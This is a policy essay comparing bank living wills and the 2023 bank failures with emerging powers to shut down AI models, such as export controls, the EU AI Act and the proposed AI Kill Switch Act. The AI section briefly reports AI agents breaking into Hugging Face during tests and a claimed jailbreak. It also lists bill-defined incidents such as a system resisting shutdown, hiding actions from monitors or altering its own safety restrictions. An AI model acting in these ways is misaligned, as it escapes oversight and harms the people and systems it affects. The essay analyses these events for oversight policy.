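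The two agencies again disagreed about one bank, Citigroup. The FDIC judged its weakness a deficiency and its plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve saw only a shortcoming, so Citigroup faced no sanction. Citigroup also had an unresolved shortcoming from its 2021 plan, in the quality and management of its data. The two problems are related, because even a good model can't accurately calculate the cost of closing a portfolio if the records are unreliable.

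The banks made the repairs largely in their computer systems. Banking Dive reports that Citigroup improved its forecasting systems, models and data, and got better at showing how closing its derivatives and trading business would affect its need for cash and capital. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (May 2026) reports that all four banks had fixed the weakness. The agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign banks.

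The Fed and FDIC were less satisfied with American Express, one of 15 organisations that filed in October 2025. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies doubted whether its plan was feasible but didn't issue a formal deficiency.

### Shorter plans and tests of readiness

The recent rule changes mostly concern the FDIC's separate plan for insured banks. In 2025, the agency stopped asking these banks to analyse hypothetical failures and dropped its credibility standard, which FDIC chair Travis Hill called "highly subjective" in a speech posted on Compliance Alliance's site. It still wanted banks to be able to quickly set up an online data room for bidders.

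In June 2026, the FDIC proposed to make the lighter approach permanent. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026) would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and remove more than half of the required contents. Banks would file every three years, without a public section. They would give the FDIC more detail about their deposits and how their computer systems fit together, but would no longer propose a strategy for handling their own failure. The FDIC also excused banks from filings due in October 2026 and throughout 2027 while it worked on the rule.

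Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) describes a companion proposal that would give large banks a discount on deposit insurance for proving that they are ready. A bank could cut its premium by half a basis point, or 0.005 percent of the balance sheet measure on which it pays, if it filled a data room with everything on the FDIC's list within 48 hours and repeated the test every three years. For a bank that pays premiums on $200 billion, the discount would be worth $10 million a year. The bank could save another $10 million a year by giving the FDIC temporary access to its deposit, loan and accounting data.

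A data-room test produces better evidence than a written promise because it shows whether the documents are there after 48 hours. But the test would be voluntary, so a badly prepared bank could skip it and pay the full premium. Banks that took the test would get at least four weeks' notice, which they wouldn't get before a bank run. The proposal would also abolish the FDIC's power to test what these banks can do.

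The section 165(d) plans for whole banking groups stay as they are for now, the law firm Freshfields notes. Gould wants to change those too, by having banks file every five to ten years and preferably by dropping the cash and capital estimates. When the FDIC's board voted on the feedback letters in May 2026, Gould (2026) abstained and called the process "extralegal" because the agencies had created binding requirements through guidance and letters.

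### Are living wills paper exercises?

Hill and Gould both doubt that long written plans are worth the effort. Hill told an audience in June that he was sceptical of "lengthy narrative plans", according to ABA Banking Journal. Gould, who has drafted living wills, says they have endless appendices and take teams months or years to produce. He thinks a director dealing with a failing bank would struggle to use one. He also points out that Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse did not fail in the way their plans described.

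He goes further and suggests that planning may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that new inefficiencies in how the FDIC resolves banks have cost $41 billion over 15 years. But the FDIC's planning rule applies only to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and almost all the banks that failed in those years were far smaller. The estimate may show the FDIC handled many failures badly, but it is weak evidence that living wills were the cause.

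Gould's account is also evidence that the plans changed the banks and were more than paperwork. He says that banking groups have restructured to meet regulators' expectations, and he understands that the cash and capital estimates have limited what some groups can do with their money. He considers this an abuse of guidance and a burden on customers. The evidence is especially useful because it comes from someone who would like to scrap many of the requirements.

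It is harder to establish how much living wills changed the banks. Banks were also adapting to stricter capital rules and the requirement to issue loss-absorbing debt, so not every closed subsidiary or extra dollar in reserve was a result of living wills. The fall from five rejected plans in 2016 to none in 2026 is also ambiguous, because the banks fixed specific problems but also learned what the examiners wanted, and the agencies' leaders became more sceptical of the whole process.

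The most useful parts of a living will are probably those that would help in almost any failure, such as cash in the right subsidiary, contracts that stay in force when the bank fails, and an accurate list of who runs what. A detailed scenario for the failure is much less useful, because the bank may fail for a different reason or at a different speed. Gould expects a major bank's failure to depart from its plan, and he criticises the agencies for asking banks to prepare for several alternatives. But if failures are likely to depart from the plan, banks have good reason to prepare for more than one kind.

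## Did resolution plans work in the bank failures of 2023?

Four large banks failed or needed rescue in less than eight weeks in 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in the United States, and Credit Suisse in Switzerland. Together they had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary by the Bank for International Settlements. These cases were the first large test of the powers and plans that governments had introduced after 2008. Only First Republic's failure followed the ordinary procedure for a failed bank. In the other three cases, officials relied on an exception to the usual rules or on emergency law.

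### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It put a lot of this money into bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose because new bonds paid more. SVB could avoid the loss by holding its bonds until they matured, but only if depositors left their money in the bank. Many depositors had far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered.

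On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities, at an expected after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and that it wanted to raise new capital. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the main international review, describes the run that followed. SVB's share price fell 60 percent on Thursday, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion by the end of the day. They were due to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The completed and expected withdrawals together equaled about two-thirds of SVB's $209 billion in assets.

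SVB's customers were unusually well placed to run on the bank. Many belonged to the same circle of investors and companies, read the same warnings on social media, and had accounts at other banks that could receive their money immediately. SVB had no daily limit on withdrawals. It could in principle have borrowed from the Federal Reserve, but it hadn't tested its ability to do so in 2022 and didn't have the right collateral and arrangements in place.

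California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday morning. If it had waited until the evening, as regulators usually do, the bank would have faced the $100 billion of withdrawals first. The FDIC had no time to look for a buyer before the closure. It moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank and promised uninsured depositors part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. This was the cheapest option for the insurance fund, and the law normally requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest.

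The FDIC tried to sell SVB over the weekend but got no acceptable offer. Depositors at other banks had seen that SVB's uninsured customers might lose money, and some began to move their own. Signature Bank in New York, which had $110 billion in assets, also faced a run, and the state regulator closed it on Sunday. That day, officials used the systemic risk exception to protect every depositor at both banks, and the FDIC set up two bridge banks. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their high-quality bonds, so that those banks wouldn't have to sell the bonds at a loss, as SVB had.

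The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits would cost $15.8 billion, of which $14.2 billion was for SVB. Other banks must by law repay this through a special charge. Shareholders lost their investments and most senior executives lost their jobs, so neither bank was bailed out in the usual sense. But the FSB warns that large depositors may expect the same protection next time, and that customers of smaller banks may not get it.

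### What SVB's living will contributed

SVB filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed three months later. The bank had grown quickly and passed the $100 billion threshold for filing only in 2021. Signature had also passed the threshold, but its first plan wasn't due until June 2023.

The FDIC found the information in the filed plans a helpful starting point but had not had time to judge whether the plans were credible. The FSB found that the regional banks lacked some of the abilities that would have helped most, such as quickly producing the records a buyer needs and persuading essential staff to stay. Longer plans would not have given the banks these abilities.

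The FDIC's own preparation was more useful. Its staff had planned for bridge banks and practised running them, so they could set up two in a weekend. Some firms were reluctant to deal with a kind of bank they didn't know, and the FDIC had to write to all financial institutions to explain that existing contracts still applied. It sold most of Signature's deposits after a week, and all of SVB's deposits and loans to First Citizens after two weeks. The FDIC was left with about $90 billion of SVB's securities and other assets to sell later.

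Supervisors had missed earlier chances to act. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's board and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks, but also found that its own supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and hadn't done enough about those they did find. This resembles the first gap Mehta sees in AI oversight, between finding a risk and acting on it. The review covers events only up to March 8, so it is evidence about supervision and not about how the FDIC handled the closure.

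SVB's British subsidiary, which had £11.6 billion in assets, failed the same weekend. The Bank of England had planned to put it through an insolvency procedure if it failed, because the subsidiary provided no service critical to the UK financial system. On Friday, customers withdrew about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours. That evening, the Bank of England announced that it intended to go ahead with the insolvency.

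The announcement attracted buyers. Officials were also worried about the effect on British technology companies, many of which borrowed from the subsidiary and kept their cash there. The Bank of England kept preparing for insolvency while it looked for a buyer. On Monday, it used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The Bank of England had done little planning for this subsidiary, but it had standard documents ready for each method of resolution and could quickly brief staff who didn't know the firm.

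### First Republic's seven weeks

First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, had about $230 billion in assets. As at SVB, most of its deposits were uninsured, and rising interest rates had hurt its business. It came under pressure when SVB failed but survived until May 1.

Other banks and the Federal Reserve helped it last that long. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic in March, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*. First Republic also borrowed from the Federal Reserve, including through the new lending programme. None of this restored confidence. When the bank revealed in April how much customers had withdrawn, its shares fell 57 percent in a week. Its managers found it hard to sell assets or raise capital.

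The extra weeks gave the FDIC time to line up a buyer before California's regulator closed First Republic. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits and nearly all the assets for $10.6 billion, and the branches opened under its ownership the same morning. Uninsured depositors lost nothing, and officials didn't need the systemic risk exception.

First Republic's failure was still expensive. The FDIC estimated it would cost the insurance fund $13 billion, and also agreed to share losses on some loans and lend JPMorgan money for five years. The sale made JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank, even larger. First Republic had filed its third resolution plan around the end of 2022, but the plan probably mattered less than having time to find a buyer. The comparison with SVB is imperfect because by May, depositors at other banks knew that officials had protected all depositors at SVB and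 Signature, and may have been less inclined to run.

### Credit Suisse had a plan ready

The authorities had months to prepare for a crisis at Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, so lack of time can't explain what happened there. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator and resolution authority, stepped up its crisis planning in the summer of 2022 and worked with authorities in the US, the UK and elsewhere. In early October, after rumours that the bank was insolvent, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. Credit Suisse had large reserves of cash and easily sold assets, and got through the month without borrowing from the central bank. The authorities then had five more months to prepare.

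SVB's failure brought the panic back. Credit Suisse also delayed publishing its full accounts, and on March 15 a widely reported statement by a large shareholder added to the alarm. That day, Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency funding, which came to 50 billion francs. It still met its capital requirements, but by Sunday, March 19, FINMA considered it no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

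FINMA planned a bail-in. The regulator had twice valued the bank for this purpose and had sent nearly final legal documents to foreign authorities on Saturday morning. Without a merger agreement by Sunday, FINMA would have gone ahead. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with new managers and capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that gives riskier loans and investments more weight. The ratio would have been so high because the bail-in would have turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares.

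Instead, Credit Suisse and its larger rival UBS agreed that Sunday to merge, with government help. The two options would have treated the bank's investors very differently:

| | Prepared bail-in | Merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of AT1 bonds | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Become shareholders of Credit Suisse | Keep their bonds |
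| New public support | Credit line of 100 billion francs | Credit lines of up to 200 billion francs and a guarantee against 9 billion francs of losses |

AT1 bonds pay a high return because they count towards the bank's capital and the bank may write them off in a crisis, as defined in the bonds' terms. Their holders rank ahead of shareholders in a normal insolvency, but the merger reversed that order.

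### Why the Swiss authorities preferred a merger

The Swiss government, the central bank and FINMA thought that a bail-in wouldn't address Credit Suisse's real problem, which was that customers no longer trusted it. The bank already had enough capital on paper. A bail-in would have added far more, but the bank would have kept its name and still needed to rebuild its business. A merger would immediately put a strong bank behind customers' deposits.

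The authorities also feared the effect on other banks. A bail-in would have imposed losses on bondholders around the world just over a week after SVB failed, when markets were already volatile. Investors might then have sold other banks' bonds or refused to lend to them. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, didn't want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank.

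The FSB concluded that resolution had been "an executable alternative" for Credit Suisse. Foreign authorities told it that they had been ready to support the bail-in and confident that it could work. Most of the 13 large investors it interviewed had expected a bail-in and thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. A Swiss expert group found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably smaller than the Swiss authorities did. The group added that nobody could reliably predict such a crisis.

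The FSB is an interested party because it wrote the international standard that the Swiss chose not to use, and many of the officials it consulted had worked on the plan. The investors gave their views in July, when the panic was over. But the calm after the merger doesn't prove the Swiss authorities' case, since a bail-in might have produced it too. The evidence shows that FINMA could have started the bail-in on Sunday evening, but it can't show whether customers would have come back on Monday.

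US securities law was another obstacle. American investors held many of the bail-in bonds, and turning them into shares would have counted as a sale of securities. Credit Suisse would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption, and the SEC doesn't approve exemptions in advance. FINMA and the bank's American lawyers had worked out an approach that FINMA expected to comply with the law, but SEC staff still thought it would be difficult to prepare all the required financial information over a weekend.

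Another gap in the plan was that FINMA had prepared only for a bail-in. It had not considered selling Credit Suisse through resolution, because a bank that size seemed too large and complex to transfer. The FSB suggests that authorities could have combined a sale with a partial bail-in that respected the normal order of losses, but they had no plan for this when UBS emerged as a buyer.

Either option needed emergency law. The government used it to suspend UBS and Credit Suisse shareholders' right to vote on the merger. A bail-in would also have needed it for the large credit line, because parliament hadn't yet passed the legislation. Officials could introduce the credit line quickly because they had spent months drafting it. Taxpayers took on a large risk, but Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August without ever using it.

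### The write-off in court

The write-off of the AT1 bonds turned out to be the part of the rescue most open to legal challenge. On the day of the merger, the government amended its emergency ordinance to let FINMA order a write-off, and FINMA did so immediately. The bonds had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs, but their market value had fallen to about 5 billion by the previous Friday.

About 3,000 bondholders appealed. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in one of the cases. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the event that would trigger a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the public support gave it cash without adding to that capital. The FSB had assumed in 2023 that public support was enough to trigger the write-off.

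Without a contractual basis, FINMA needed clear legal authority to take the bondholders' property. The court found that existing banking law was too vague and that the new article was unconstitutional. It hasn't yet decided whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

FINMA (2025) appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court put the other cases on hold. In March 2026, the supreme court refused to let three bondholders see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). The appeal was still pending on October 22, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) appeared.

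The supreme court has sided with the government in two related cases. It rejected a former shareholder's claim for compensation and accepted in its written reasons that the conditions for emergency law existed in March 2023, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In October 2026, it upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. Those judgments may encourage FINMA, but neither settles whether the terms of the bonds allowed the write-off.

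Bondholders have also taken legal action outside Switzerland. *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reports that a US appeals court in New York rejected a claim against Switzerland in July 2026. *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (IISD, 2026) counts at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties, which let foreign investors bring claims against a government. The authorities completed the rescue in one weekend, but more than three years later they still didn't know who would finally bear a loss of 16.5 billion francs.

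### Speed, contagion or uncertain law

Officials might set a resolution plan aside because the run is too fast for it, because they fear it will spread the panic, or because they aren't sure it is legal. The 2023 cases support these explanations to different degrees.

SVB's failure is the best evidence that speed was the problem. The FDIC couldn't hold its usual secret auction because depositors were about to withdraw most of their money within two days, whereas with First Republic it had enough time to hold one. But speed doesn't explain why officials abandoned the payout they had announced for SVB on Friday. They had already closed the bank by then, so the remaining depositors could no longer run.

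Fear of contagion explains that decision much better. American officials protected SVB's uninsured depositors because customers of other banks were reacting to the losses those depositors might suffer. The Swiss authorities also gave contagion as one of their main reasons for avoiding a bail-in. Their fear is harder to assess because they acted before any bondholder had suffered a loss, whereas American officials had already seen customers move deposits.

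The Credit Suisse case gives the legal explanation limited support, and the other cases give it even less. The questions about US securities law were real, but FINMA was prepared to go ahead with resolution despite them. The merger also created new legal risks because it relied on emergency powers and on a write-off that a court later found unlawful, so legal certainty was probably not the authorities' main reason for choosing it.

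Each time officials changed the plan, they also gave customers or investors more protection than the original would have. SVB's uninsured depositors got all their money, its British customers avoided an insolvency, and the holders of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds kept them. An official who imposes losses during a panic may get the blame for whatever happens next, while the cost of a guarantee is uncertain and may never have to be paid. Officials may therefore not use a plan that depends on imposing losses, even when it is ready.

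### Reforms since 2023

American regulators first tried to make losses easier to impose by proposing, in August 2023, to extend the requirement for loss-absorbing debt to large banks beyond the very biggest. The FSB thought enough of this debt could have prevented the runs on the regional banks or made them much smaller. The FDIC also considered higher deposit insurance for accounts that businesses use to pay staff and suppliers, but these accounts are hard to define without letting other depositors use them to get around the insurance limit.

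The FDIC's proposed data-room test is meant to fix a problem from 2023, when the agency had no time to organize records for buyers before SVB closed. But the FDIC's proposed filing threshold of $100 billion is the same as in 2023, so a bank that grows as fast as SVB did could again fail soon after filing its first plan, or before filing one.

The FSB (2023) kept its international standard and planned further work on how to apply it. Its review recommended that authorities prepare more than one method of resolution, study how a bail-in would affect markets, and arrange emergency funding in advance. The FSB also planned to work with the SEC on the problem of converting bonds held by American investors.

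On October 1, 2025, the day of the court's ruling, the Swiss government published provisions that put AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders and define when FINMA can order a write-off. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) describes them as a new law. The larger political fight is over UBS's capital. On September 23, 2026, the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 to make UBS fund 90 percent of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with its highest-quality capital, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). Shareholders would then bear nearly all of any loss in those subsidiaries' value before it reached the Swiss bank's creditors.

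*Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a committee of the lower house backed the same rule on November 24 by 13 votes to 12. Parliament had not yet given its final approval. UBS estimates that it would need about $16 billion of extra capital under the rule. UBS is now much larger than before the merger, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it, so the authorities could not repeat their 2023 solution if UBS failed.

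## Who can order an AI system stopped today?

In 2023 Switzerland already had a bank resolution law, even though the government chose not to use it. The US government had no law written for stopping an AI model when it wanted to stop two of them in June 2026, so it used export controls. The European Union does have a law that lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market. Congress and California are considering shutdown powers, and some developers have paused work of their own accord. In early December 2026, the main options were:

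| Measure | Status | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to a model |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | A model's availability in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing directly, since it requires only plans and reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | An AI system involved in a serious incident outside testing |
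| California's November recommendations | No bill yet | A dangerous model in an emergency, and some use of AI to build AI |
| Developers' own pauses | Voluntary | Whatever the developer chooses |

### Laws already in force

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the letter put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

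The letter concerned only foreigners, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available and describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

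Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified, because the government did not publish it. When describing the problem, the official spoke of Mythos, while Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The official said the restriction would last until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps a few weeks. Anthropic therefore couldn't end it just by fixing its models.

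A company has few ways to challenge such an order in court. The main statute in this area, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the judicial review that applies to federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power. It may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

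The European procedure suits a long investigation better than an emergency. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or through independent experts, and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measures. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine or change its size.

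The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that does harm during an internal test. The Commission's power also applies only within the EU, so it can have a model withdrawn in France but can't make an American company switch it off in Texas.

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, contains no shutdown power. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The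 law doesn't let the office order the developer to do anything about the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would create an explicit federal power to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, because otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

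The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system or builds it into another system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

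These conditions leave gaps. A young company could train a very capable model and earn less than $500 million in its first year. A developer that only publishes its weights for download would probably not be covered, because it doesn't host the model. The revenue condition is also ambiguous. The sponsors probably meant revenue from all of a company's large systems, but if the condition refers to a single model, even the largest developer's newest model would be exempt at first, because it earned nothing the year before.

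The bill is just as unclear about whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast interprets it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill puts that condition in its definition of the company, and defines the system by computing cost alone. If a developer sells one large model, the bill might therefore also cover another that it has never released.

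The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle some of these questions when updating the two definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of the law taking effect and once a year after that. The Secretary would have to consider a system's capabilities, how its weights are made available, and the burden on small businesses. A Secretary who disliked the law could use these updates to narrow it.

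Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut down the whole system. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky. The Secretary would write these rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects computer networks.

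The bill also describes milder measures. A company might slow a model down, give it less computing power or disable one ability, such as writing code that exploits security flaws. It might also move the services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. If a hospital used the model to sort incoming test results, for example, an older version could take over while the company investigated the new one. The bill requires the Secretary only to consider this graduated framework, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would establish the framework.

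### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds don't require any harm. They include interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and cases where the system hides an ability, intention or action from the people or programs monitoring it. They also include "loss of control", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

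The words "has occurred" therefore matter most when the danger is that people will misuse a model. Suppose a developer discovers that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The model has hidden nothing and followed every instruction, and nobody has yet used it to make the virus. This probably isn't a covered incident, so the Secretary would have to wait for a disaster or persuade the company to act. Bank regulators, by contrast, must step in while a failing bank still has some capital left.

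The bill requires an incident before an emergency order can be issued, but some supporters describe it as if it allowed earlier action. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the passage about the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to carry out.

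An incident also doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as searching for a system's flaws in a controlled environment, using an attacker's methods. The exception makes sense because testers often provoke a model into resisting shutdown or deceiving its monitors to find out whether it can. If each of these tests counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to stop running them.

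But nearly all of the known break-ins of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, began in tests. The government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, so the attack on Hugging Face was no longer part of a test. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their test tasks. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so either side might win.

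The bill's emergency power probably would not have applied to either the July break-in or the June order against Anthropic, though the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both. A claim that someone has jailbroken a model doesn't by itself fit any of the kinds of incident the bill covers. Timing may partly explain the poor fit with the July break-in, since the text that Lieu's office published has a print date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

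The government might also learn of an incident too late. Companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it.

### From an order to a court

The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but neither can veto it. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it can include any of the measures that companies must be able to carry out.

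As soon as practicable, the company would then have to tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), so that investigators could examine the model and the company could turn it back on if the Secretary or a court allowed it. The Secretary would check compliance through an audit, inspection or other technical review. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

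A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If it received the order at noon on Monday and petitioned at noon on Wednesday, the Secretary would have until noon the following Monday to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, and if the Secretary didn't answer in time, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

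Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the FDIC take over a large financial group, puts the court's review at a different point:

| | Takeover under Title II | Order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Two agencies by two-thirds votes, then the Treasury Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Court review beforehand | Yes, if the company's directors object | None |
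| Deadline for the court | 24 hours | None |
| What the court considers | Whether the company is a financial company, and whether it is in or near default | The bill sets no limits |
| Compensation | Creditors get at least what a liquidation would have paid | None |

The AI company would have to shut its model down before it could contest the order, but it could raise more objections. It could dispute whether an incident had occurred, whether a shutdown was proportionate, and perhaps whether the bill covered its system.

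Later review makes more sense for a model than for a bank. Once the FDIC has sold a bank, a judge can't easily give it back, whereas a company can restart a model from its preserved weights. But if the court took three months to overturn a wrongful order, many customers would have moved to a competitor, and the bill offers the company no compensation for losing them. The bill doesn't forbid the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, so a company with a strong argument could ask for a suspension on the first day.

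Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and the limit for other violations is $2 million a day. The Secretary would first have to give notice and hold a hearing. A company with $500 million in annual sales takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would soon ruin it. A company with $36.5 billion in sales takes in $100 million a day and could pay the penalty for some time if it thought the model was worth it. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be about $1.1 billion, which the maximum American penalty would reach in 55 days. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

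The bill relies on the company to carry out the order, so it works only on copies of the model that the company controls.

### California's recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that revived a kill switch requirement from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order asked for advice and did not itself require companies to build a kill switch, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and law. They were to consider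 options including placing independent inspectors inside frontier developers.

California published its recommendations on November 18. They include verified plans for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The federal bill would give the Secretary a broader role, with no need to wait for a refusal. California's plan would leave most decisions with the people who know the system best, but officials might lose hours finding out whether the company was refusing or just slow.

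The recommendations cover earlier stages of development than the federal bill does. They would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap could apply before anyone outside the company had used the new model. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research.

The advisers also want California to find out about problems sooner. They propose cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers. Independent auditors would test models, and the state might assign an auditor to each company. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

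None of this is law. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation. For now, California can go to court after an attack, as its attorney general has done by suing OpenAI to hold it responsible for the July hacking.

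### Pauses by the developers

Until a legislature acts, the person most able to stop an American model is usually the head of the company that made it. Developers used this power several times in 2026, mostly on training, testing and future releases. After the July break-in, OpenAI halted tests and delayed some training, but customers kept access to its existing products.

Anthropic announced broader measures on November 30, and Amodei said no incident had prompted them. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,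 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

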